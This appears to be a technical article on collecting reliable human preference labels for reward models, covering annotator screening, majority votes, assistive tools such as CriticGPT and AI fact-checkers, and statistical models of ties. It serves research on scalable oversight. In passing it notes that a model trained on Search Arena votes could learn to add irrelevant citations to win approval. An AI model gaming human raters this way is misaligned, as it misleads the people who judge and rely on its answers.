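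Preference labels are probably even harder to check, because a click has no writing style to examine. Requiring annotators to explain their choices gives the team some text to inspect, but it also gives annotators more incentive to use a chatbot. Gold questions are little help, since a chatbot will get most clear-cut pairs right. Annotators who consult the same chatbot also share its errors, so their labels may agree unusually well.

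Most of the 44 researchers had taken precautions against chatbot use. The most common were warnings and attention checks, and about a third of those who took precautions disabled copying and pasting. These measures can reduce chatbot use but don't eliminate it, and a warning may even give people the idea of using a chatbot.

Keeping chatbots out doesn't guarantee good labels either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 US crowdworkers repeat text-labelling tasks, most taken from 14 published papers, with copying and pasting disabled and several checks for bots. The crowdworkers still agreed with human coders consistently less than language models did.

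### Majority votes

Screening never removes every mistake, so many teams collect several labels per pair and take the majority. Suppose that three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

A majority vote among three annotators raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and a vote among five raises it to 94.2%. If each annotator is right 50% of the time, the majority is also right 50% of the time, however many people vote. Below 50%, voting lowers accuracy. When three annotators are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

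The calculation fails when annotators share errors. Suppose that 10% of the pairs contain a convincing falsehood that fools everyone, and that each annotator is right on 88.9% of the remaining pairs, so each is still right on 80% overall. A majority of three is now right on 86.9% of pairs instead of 89.6%, and adding more annotators cannot raise that above 90%. If the falsehoods account for all of the errors, voting does not improve accuracy.

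Voting also helps less when some pairs are harder than others, even if nothing misleads the annotators. Suppose annotators are always right on half of the pairs and right 60% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is again 80%, but a majority of three reaches only 82.4%, because all the errors fall on the hard pairs, where voting corrects few of them.

### How many judgments an evaluation needs

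People also compare responses to find out which of two models is better. In that case individual labels may be wrong as long as the overall result is right. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates how many judgments this takes. If people prefer the better model's response with probability ½ + δ, the number is about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

If one model wins 60% of comparisons against another, it takes 263 judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. It takes about 1,050 judgments if the model wins 55% of comparisons, and about 6,600 if it wins 52%. Ties don't count towards these totals.

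Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two models. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 32 percentage points, large enough to detect with 26 votes. Six of the pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and a typical one would need about 500 votes. Close contests were more common in code generation, where 41% of comparisons fell within 10 points. An evaluation may therefore be inconclusive only because it collected too few judgments.

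Lee recommends estimating one model's winning margin over another from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, which implies that a full test needs 731 comparisons. But the margin of error on that win rate is about 14 percentage points either way, so the full test might need fewer than 70, or the models could be equally good. A pilot of that size can identify a large difference, but it can't reliably estimate how many comparisons are needed to detect a small one.

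The formula also assumes that judgments are independent. If every judgment had a correlation of 0.001 with every other, even an unlimited number of them would be no more informative than 1,000 independent ones, which is too few to confirm a 55% win rate. Lee found almost no such correlation among votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena, but that check would not reveal a bias common to all prompts, such as a preference for long answers.

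### Repeat labels or more pairs?

With a fixed budget, a team can have three people label each pair or have one person label each of three times as many pairs. Lee's formula helps to compare the two. Suppose that error-free labels would favour model B on 55% of prompts, but each label has an independent 20% chance of being the wrong way round. B then wins 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53% of labels. The errors have shrunk the margin from 5 points to 3, a factor of 1 − 2*e* = 0.6. The number of judgments depends on the square of the margin, so each label carries roughly

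$$(1-2e)^2 = 0.6^2 = 0.36$$

times as much information as an error-free one. The approximation works best for close comparisons.

A majority of three has an error rate of 10.4%, so its information is (1 − 0.208)² = 0.63. Three single labels on different pairs carry 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. The difference is large when we work out what it takes to detect B's lead:

| Method | Pairs needed | Labels needed |
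|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | about 2,920 | about 2,920 |
| Majority of three | about 1,680 | about 5,030 |

A 3–0 vote is more trustworthy than a 2–1 vote, but recording the split as well as the winner raises the information only from 0.63 to 0.66. Calling in the third annotator only when the first two disagree gives the same winner with an average of 2.32 labels per pair, but 2.32 single labels on different pairs would carry 0.84. Under these assumptions, a majority of three carries at most three-quarters of the information in three single labels on different pairs, whatever the error rate.

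The same reasoning applies roughly to training a reward model, since independent errors average out across pairs. In the coin-toss model, 1 − 2*e* equals θ, so labels from an annotator who reads 60% of the pairs are worth 36% as much as labels from one who reads them all.

Collecting more pairs is the better choice only if new pairs are cheap to prepare. With a 20% error rate, collecting three votes per pair is better value once preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one judgment, which could happen if specialists have to write the prompts.

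Repeat labels are also useful when a particular label has to be right, as in a test set or a gold question. Unlike single labels, they show which annotators are unreliable and which pairs people disagree on. The HelpSteer2 team started with three annotators per sample and added two more only if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, for an average of 3.41 annotators per sample.

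### Rechecking labels that reward models contradict

A team that collects one label per pair can get second opinions on only the labels that look wrong. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, suggest asking annotators to recheck a label when every reward model in a committee contradicts it. Rechecking the 7.11% of Anthropic-HH labels that all eight of their models contradicted would take about 11,500 judgments, compared with about 162,000 for relabelling everything. In one of these pairs, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the annotator chose a response that advised asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

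Reviewers need more options than keeping or reversing a label, because mislabelling didn't explain every case where new annotators also disagreed with the original label. Yeh and colleagues attributed 18% of these cases to subjective requests or to differing criteria or thresholds. In another 18%, both responses were harmful, false or irrelevant.

Yeh and colleagues proposed the recheck but did not test it during collection. Eight models may also agree because they share a mistake. Such models often learn from the same kinds of data, including UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from GPT-4. Reviewers could defer to the committee if they know which pairs it flagged. It is safer to hide the original label and mix flagged pairs with ordinary ones.

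### The HelpSteer3-Preference pipeline

HelpSteer3-Preference combines many of these controls. It contains 40,476 pairs covering general requests, science and engineering, code, and 13 languages other than English. Wang and colleagues describe the process:

1. Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language.
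2. Three to five people judged each pair independently. They chose from six answers, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. A seventh answer was "neither response is valid".
3. Annotators explained each choice in one or two sentences. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models, and both companies took measures to enforce the ban.
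4. The researchers removed every pair that at least one annotator had called invalid on both sides.
5. From the remaining answers they kept the three closest to one another. They dropped the pair if even these differed by more than two points.
6. They averaged the three answers and rounded the result. Pairs that came out at zero stayed in the published dataset but not in the training data for reward models.

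For example, if the answers were −3, 2, 2 and 3, the −3 would be dropped as an outlier and the rest would become a 2. If the answers were −3, −1, 2 and 3, dropping the −3 would leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be discarded.

The resulting weighted kappa is 0.890. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering. The effect of the filtering alone is visible in an earlier dataset with nearly the same rules, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2-Preference*:

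| Answers included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All preferences | 0.489 |
| Three closest answers, at most two points apart | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs that average zero | 0.878 |

No annotator changed an answer between the first row and the last. Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with all annotations kept, but this comparison is looser because those preferences came from subtracting separate ratings of the two responses. The gap between 0.389 and 0.890 therefore reflects more than filtering.

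Filtering like this would produce a high kappa even from random answers. If three people picked from the six answers at random, 28% of pairs would survive the two-point rule, and weighted kappa among those pairs would be about 0.83. With five people guessing, every pair would survive, because at least three must favour the same response, and answers on the same side are never more than two points apart. The unfiltered 0.489 is therefore better evidence that the annotators were judging the responses rather than guessing.

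The filter also removes careful minority views along with careless outliers, so it discards many of the contested pairs that could show where people's preferences differ. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily make labels more useful for training. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the multilingual part has the lowest agreement (kappa 0.857) and the code part has the highest (0.897). Yet the model trained on the multilingual part scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors, while the model trained on the code part scored 73.5%. The two parts also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't show that disagreement helps.

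## Helping annotators judge long or technical responses

Gold questions and minimum times help ensure that annotators read the responses, but someone who reads every word can still miss a wrong date in a long biography or a bug in code that uses an unfamiliar library. Annotators who miss such errors tend to judge by what they can see, such as how confident the text sounds. Because they often make the same mistakes, majority votes don't correct them. A team can either make the errors easier to find or hire people who are better at finding them.

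### What careful annotators miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives an early estimate of how much different kinds of error lower annotators' ratings of overall quality. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while false statements and distortions of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers slipped in a response to a different prompt, annotators rated it below the response next to it over 97% of the time.

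Annotators also missed errors. In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or authoritatively. The researchers checked a sample themselves and found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had, with the widest gap for the authoritative responses. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers warrant more confidence.

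People still miss errors in text from newer models. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of long factual answers with GPT-4o mini and planted errors in one answer of each pair. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs ties, on average, and picked the answer without the planted errors in 76.83% of the rest.

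People can prefer responses with citations even when the citations don't support the claims. On *Search Arena* (2025), a site where users compare answers from models that search the web, citations that supported a claim had an estimated effect on preference of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had a similar effect of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A model trained on these votes could learn to add citations whether or not they are relevant.

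Other groups of users are less easily impressed by long responses or many citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, users preferred citations that matched the claims, and length had a smaller effect (0.141) than on Search Arena (0.33). In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised responses whose inline citations didn't match the reference list. These users may know more about their subjects, or the questions may make them think harder about sources.

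Findings about presentation also don't carry over from AI judges to people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs in which one response had headings, bullet points and bold text. They preferred the formatted response in 57% of their verdicts, which is consistent with no preference. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

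### Splitting responses into claims

Comparing two long responses means remembering one while reading the other. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that does some of this work:

1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each. "He has written and directed two short films" becomes "He has written two short films" and "He has directed two short films".
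2. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The interface shows less relevant claims in a lighter grey.
3. The software draws a line between similar claims in the two responses and labels it with a keyword. Pointing at a claim highlights its counterpart and the original passage.

Annotators can also fold the claims away and read only the original text.

In the main study, 160 people from Prolific each judged five pairs with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side layout. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without, a gain of 4.7 points. The gain rose to 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues left out people who reported complete certainty. Judgments with DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average.

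"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels in Anthropic-HH. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with those labels only about 63% of the time. Random errors in the labels would make DxHF's benefit look smaller than it is, but the benefit would look larger than it is if the original annotators shared a bias that DxHF strengthens, such as a preference for responses that make more separate points.

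The study also used only ten pairs, so a single wrong reference label could noticeably change the result. The researchers removed questions that require specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal. DxHF may help people compare what two responses contain, but the study didn't test whether it helps them spot technical errors.

In a smaller study with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links, and about 63% without the fading. Each figure comes from 108 judgments and has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it's unclear which feature matters most.

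### When the extra 18 seconds pay

The formula for the information in a label, (1 − 2*e*)², gives a way to compare accuracy with time. The error rate *e* is 38.4% for the ordinary layout and 33.7% for DxHF:

$$\frac{(1 - 2 \times 0.337)^2}{(1 - 2 \times 0.384)^2} = \frac{0.106}{0.054} \approx 1.97$$

A DxHF label therefore carries almost twice as much information. Random errors in the reference labels don't affect this ratio, because they shrink both margins by the same factor.

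If an ordinary judgment takes *t* seconds, DxHF gives more information per hour when

$$\frac{t + 18}{t} < 1.97, \quad \text{or} \quad t > 18.5 \text{ seconds}$$

The average judgment in the study almost certainly took longer than that, because each response had at least five sentences and a pair takes over half a minute to read. The average was also under three minutes, since a half-hour session included ten judgments, two tutorials and a questionnaire. If an ordinary judgment takes one minute, DxHF provides about 52% more information per hour.

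However, the estimate depends heavily on the size of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a margin of error of roughly 4 points around the 4.7-point gain. If the true gain is only half a point, DxHF is worth using only when an ordinary judgment takes more than three minutes.

The simplest policy is to make the claims optional, since several participants said they found DxHF useful for complicated questions but distracting for simple ones.

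### Marking good and bad passages

An annotator can also highlight the passages that make a response good or bad. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to do this for pairs of answers to difficult questions about a document. The annotators ticked reasons from a list for each highlighted passage and chose the better response in each pair. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per response.

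Marking passages and making a choice took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for a choice alone. The increase is only 9% because most of the time goes into reading. By the information formula, marking would justify the extra time if it raised the accuracy of the choice from 80% to 81.3%, even if nobody used the marked passages. But CH-Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether marking makes choices more accurate.

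Instead, they used the marks to create new training data. The model that wrote the response revised one disliked passage at a time, and each revision formed a preference pair with the version before it. The differences within these pairs are easier to interpret than those between unrelated responses, where one may have better facts and the other better prose.

Human judges preferred the model trained on these revisions to one trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval was wide, from 4 to 247 points. The revision method also included an extra stage of training on the fully revised answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the marks. The trained model had only 8 billion parameters, and the method may help a stronger model less.

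Annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. Nobody had to mark every fault, so they could mark different passages without disagreeing. For the same reason, the lack of a mark isn't evidence that a passage is correct. Annotators also won't highlight a false claim if they don't recognise it as false.

### Randomising the order

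The position of a response can decide a close judgment. Suppose an annotator picks the left response in 10% of pairs, regardless of content. If one model's responses always appear on the left, that model will win 55% of comparisons against an equally good rival. Randomising the order brings the expected win rate back to 50%.

Randomising the order makes the errors from this habit average out, whereas a fixed order would teach the reward model to favour whatever appears on the left. Individual labels can still be wrong. The 10% of labels that come from the habit become random choices, so 5% of labels are wrong on pairs with a clear answer, and each label carries 81% (0.9²) as much information as it would without the habit.

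Each annotator should see the responses in a separately randomized order. In the formatting test for *Judging the Judges*, this kept annotators from learning to expect the formatted response on a particular side. It also keeps position bias from favoring the same response in a pair across all annotators.

### Finding evidence on the web

Checking facts takes time, but software can do the searching. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker for sentences from Gemini, Google's language model. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of annotators, then compared their accuracy on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about.

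Annotators benefited most from seeing search results with selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which was not a significant difference. Search results without the quotations had no detectable effect, so much of the benefit seems to come from finding the right passage.

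The benefit disappeared as annotators gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of annotators, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. A team may therefore need to retest its tools as its annotators improve.

Searching without enough background knowledge can make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes doing research. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose afterward even when the answer was wrong.

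Participants answered correctly 74% of the time. They would have done slightly better by always accepting GPT-4's answer. A second group, which also received research questions written by GPT-4, scored 73%. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of its research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Some participants treated a claim as confirmed when they found no evidence against it. An annotation form can discourage this by offering separate answers for "a source confirms this" and "I found nothing against it". Annotators should also quote the passage they relied on, so a reviewer can tell whether it supports the claim or only mentions the same topic.

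### Specialist annotators

Someone who knows the subject can notice an error without knowing in advance what to look for. But experience in a broad field may not be enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's contractors review code in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals, yet they caught far fewer of the bugs than AI models did.

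McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to the brevity of the human reviews, then to gaps in specific knowledge, such as how a particular library works, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. A programme such as HelpSteer3-Preference, which requires a relevant degree or software experience, still has to match people to topics within their field, because a cardiologist isn't necessarily qualified to judge an answer about eye surgery.

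Planted errors test for this knowledge better than easy gold questions. The team knows what is wrong with the response and can make the error as subtle as the ones annotators will face. The contractors in the OpenAI study had to check that an AI critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

Specialists are expensive, but their labels can be worth the price. The non-experts who judged responses with planted errors picked the right one in 77% of decisive judgments. By the information formula, their labels carry (1 − 0.46)², or 0.29, times as much information as perfect ones. The figure for a specialist who is right 95% of the time would be 0.81, so it would make sense to pay the specialist up to 2.8 times as much per judgment. A specialist is worth almost any price if most non-experts prefer the wrong response.

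This is a reason to send specialists only the technical pairs. None of the studies above compared specialists and non-experts on the same preference pairs, so a team should run that comparison before paying for specialists. Specialists may also disagree about which of two correct answers is better, so they need written criteria.

If no suitable specialist is available, training can take account of what the annotators know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well a person's choices are likely to match their real preferences. A simple version multiplies the difference in scores by a number β:

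$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When β is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When β is 0, the formula treats the annotator's choice as random, so the label has no effect on the scores. In a test with unreliable feedback, the paper's adjustment led to preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. However, it is difficult to estimate an annotator's knowledge of each topic. And if most annotators prefer a convincing falsehood, a low β reduces the effect of their labels but doesn't turn them into evidence against the falsehood.

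### AI critiques

An AI critique points out possible faults and leaves the judgment to the annotator. OpenAI first tried the idea on summaries of stories and articles. McAleese and colleagues later trained CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors planted bugs in answers from ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well.

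On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, but it more often flagged trivial points or bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT produced by itself.

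A test on other kinds of answers gives some idea of how often critiques hold up. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques lowered the rating this much only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some contractors may also have deferred to the critique.

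In the other 76% of cases, the contractor didn't find a problem of that size. Even a good critic will produce many false alarms when serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 answers contain a serious error, and a critic flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It will flag 8 answers with a serious error and 18 without one, so fewer than a third of its warnings are justified.

Annotators often accept wrong advice. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, annotators who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people who had no help. These effects largely cancelled out, so the AI's help produced no significant overall gain. When more experienced annotators also saw the AI's confidence, they were less accurate than with no help.

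In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so people were mostly adopting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones.

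Overall accuracy can hide an annotator's failure to catch the critic's mistakes. If a critic is right on 95% of pairs, an annotator who always agrees with it will also be right on 95% and will catch none of its mistakes. The team could get the same labels from the critic alone. In a pilot, the team should therefore include some critiques it knows are wrong and report annotators' accuracy on those separately.

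The effort required to disagree also affects how well annotators catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. An annotation form should therefore require as much explanation for accepting a critique as for rejecting it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

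Asking annotators for a first judgment before showing them the critique may also help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Collecting the first judgment also records which labels the critique changed, so a specialist can check a sample of them.

Another option is to divide the work by the AI's confidence. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and sent the remaining sentences to people. Accuracy over the whole set was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% with unaided people handling the doubtful sentences, and 91.3% when those people also saw the quoted evidence. Practice may explain some of the last improvement, because the annotators who saw the evidence took part later and may have done earlier rounds.

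This depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar division across a wider range of tasks, because GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

### Judging tone, coherence and intent

Some qualities belong to a response as a whole. A message of condolence can sound cold even if every statement in it is appropriate, and an essay's sentences can all be true but in an order that makes no sense. Splitting these texts into claims removes the wording and transitions that the annotator needs to judge, and Shi and colleagues say DxHF isn't suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Web searches don't help either, since an annotator can't look up whether a message sounds sincere.

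Marking passages can identify a rude phrase, but not an argument that becomes incoherent over several pages. An AI critique might point out either problem, but an annotator who can't verify it must rely on the AI's taste. To assess tone and coherence, annotators need to read the full original text and give their own judgment before they see any claims or critiques.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller ones, then had people answer the ones it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on difficult questions about long stories, but the method got every answer wrong on three sets of questions about deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

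## Letting annotators reject both responses

Better tools and specialist knowledge can help an annotator see that both responses are wrong, but in a forced choice the annotator still has to pick one. Extra answer options solve this only if each has one clear meaning and training uses it properly.

### What a forced choice does with two bad responses

Yeh and colleagues describe some pairs in which both responses give a workable way to kill birds or cheat in exams. Labels on such pairs may reflect only chance or a minor detail.

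Suppose both responses explain how to cheat, but one has a friendlier opening, and 60% of annotators choose it for that reason. The best-fitting score gap is 0.41 in favour of the friendlier response, so the reward model learns that friendliness is good. Because the cheating advice is in both responses, it doesn't affect the gap, and the model learns nothing about it. A refusal might have been better than either response, but the annotators weren't shown one.

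Random choices would cancel out if every pair had many labels, but most pairs have only one, so training treats whichever response the annotator picked as the winner. DPO weights each pair in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. That probability is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores and falls to 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2. Clear pairs therefore lose influence as the model learns them, while arbitrary labels keep theirs because they follow no rule that the model could learn.

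Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, observed this in machine translation. They added pairs of translations with nearly identical quality scores to the training data and labelled the slightly higher-scoring one as the winner. The pull stayed high throughout training, and the model learned less from the clear pairs than it did without the added pairs.

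A forced choice between two bad responses can still be useful, because one wrong answer can be much closer to the truth than another, and one piece of harmful advice much more dangerous. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that pairwise labels teach a model only to rank responses. That ranking can still be useful, though, and it is lost when annotators mark "both bad" instead of comparing the responses.

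### Four answers that forms often merge

An annotator who doesn't want to pick a winner may mean one of four things:

| Answer | Is either response acceptable? | Which is better? | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | Yes, both | Possibly one of them | Compare them, or train on the pair as a tie |
| Both bad | No | Possibly one of them | Find a better response |
| Equal | Unknown | Neither | Ask whether they are acceptable |
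| Cannot judge | Unknown | Unknown | Add context or ask someone else |

Many annotation forms combine several reasons for rejecting both responses into one option. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) asked annotators with science or engineering degrees to compare answers to reasoning questions and showed them the correct answer. Annotators could choose A, B, "Tie", or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option covered wrong answers, malformed answers and items that nobody could judge reliably. Annotators chose "Tie" for 36.5% of the 1,500 pairs and "Both bad / cannot judge" for 8.3%, or about 125 pairs.

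Nobody can tell from those 125 labels whether the models failed or the questions were faulty. If both answers were wrong, the models need more training, whereas an ambiguous question should be rewritten or removed.

Sun and colleagues then counted both "Tie" and the merged option as half a win for each model. Under this rule, two models that answer everything correctly each score 50%, and so do two models that answer everything wrongly. This did little harm in their study, which only checked whether people ranked the models in the same order as an automatic scorer. But the same labels would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is good enough to release.

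The annotation guidelines of CH-Wang and colleagues reserve the tie option for responses that are "genuinely indistinguishable (or equally poor)", so two excellent responses and two useless ones would get the same label.

### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties, even between responses with equal scores. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) extended it to allow them. Both extensions are easiest to write with strengths instead of scores, where a response with score *r* has strength λ = *e*<sup>*r*</sup>.

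Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge can't perceive very small differences. As *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains, a tie then means that the objects don't differ or that the judge's perception isn't sharp enough. The probabilities are

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \nu\lambda_B}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A + \nu\lambda_B)(\lambda_B + \nu\lambda_A)}$$

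where the sign ~ stands for a tie and ν is at least 1. The formula for a win is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula with a handicap: A's lead must first make up for ln ν points.

Davidson instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}$$

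Here ν ≥ 0 is the model's only extra parameter. It describes how common ties are (*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, 2019).

Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1, so that their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. A's chance of winning under Rao-Kupper is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3 × 2.72), or 47.5%. The full results are:

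| | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 73.1% | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| Tie | – | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| B wins | 26.9% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, A wins 73% of comparisons under Davidson's model, the same as under Bradley-Terry, but 81% under Rao-Kupper. Davidson's model is therefore convenient for a team that has some data with a tie option and some without, because the same score gap predicts the same odds of a win versus a loss in both.

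The value of ν should reflect how often annotators, given the form and its instructions, call equally good responses a tie. If they do so only 10% of the time, the right value is about 1.22 for Rao-Kupper and 0.11 for Davidson.

### Ties and absolute quality

Neither formula can distinguish two good responses from two bad ones. Adding a constant *c* to both scores multiplies both strengths by *e*<sup>*c*</sup>, which cancels from the top and bottom of every fraction. A tie pulls the two scores together, but either formula gives the same probabilities whether both scores are 5 or both are −5.

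To learn about absolute quality, a model needs labels on single responses. A simple illustration, which isn't taken from any of the studies here, is to let each response pass with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - t)}}$$

where *t* is the annotator's threshold. A response that scores exactly *t* passes half the time. Suppose that *t* is 0, A scores −2 and B scores −1.5. A then passes 12% of the time and B 18%. If the two verdicts are independent, both responses fail with probability

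$$0.881 \times 0.818 \approx 0.72$$

If both scores rise by 4, to 2 and 2.5, B still wins 62% of direct comparisons, but the chance that both responses fail drops from 72% to 0.9%. These two situations can be distinguished with a handful of pass-or-fail verdicts, but not with comparisons alone.

In training, a "both bad" verdict lowers both scores. The downward pull on each score equals the response's predicted chance of passing, so it is 0.73 for a response that scores 1 and only 0.12 for one that scores −2. The reward model can therefore learn to penalise the advice on cheating that both responses shared.

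### Experiments on training with ties

Training on ties can improve a model, even though a tie doesn't show how good either response is. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SoliReward* on AI-generated videos, which annotators marked as pass or fail on criteria such as physical plausibility and whether bodies were deformed. The researchers turned these marks into pairs in which every video that passed beats every video that failed, and two videos that passed tie, with half a win each.

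Adding the ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy, which rose from 77.6% to 78.3%, but it had a larger effect on the video generator trained with that model. The generator's score on a benchmark of how realistic people look was 0.843 before this training, 0.869 after training without ties and 0.900 after training with them. Lian and colleagues explain that ties keep the scores of acceptable videos close together. Without ties, a reward model can score some acceptable videos far above others because of an irrelevant feature, which the generator then learns to exploit.

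A "both bad" verdict on two videos is different from a tie, because one video may be far more deformed than the other. Training on it as a tie teaches the reward model to ignore real differences between bad responses.

The videos in a pair can also come from different prompts, which partly solves the problem of the missing constant. Ordinary comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt, so two bad answers to one question could score higher than two good answers to another. Pairing a pass on one prompt with a fail on another puts all the prompts on a common scale. This may be harder with text than with video, because what counts as acceptable varies more from one request to another.

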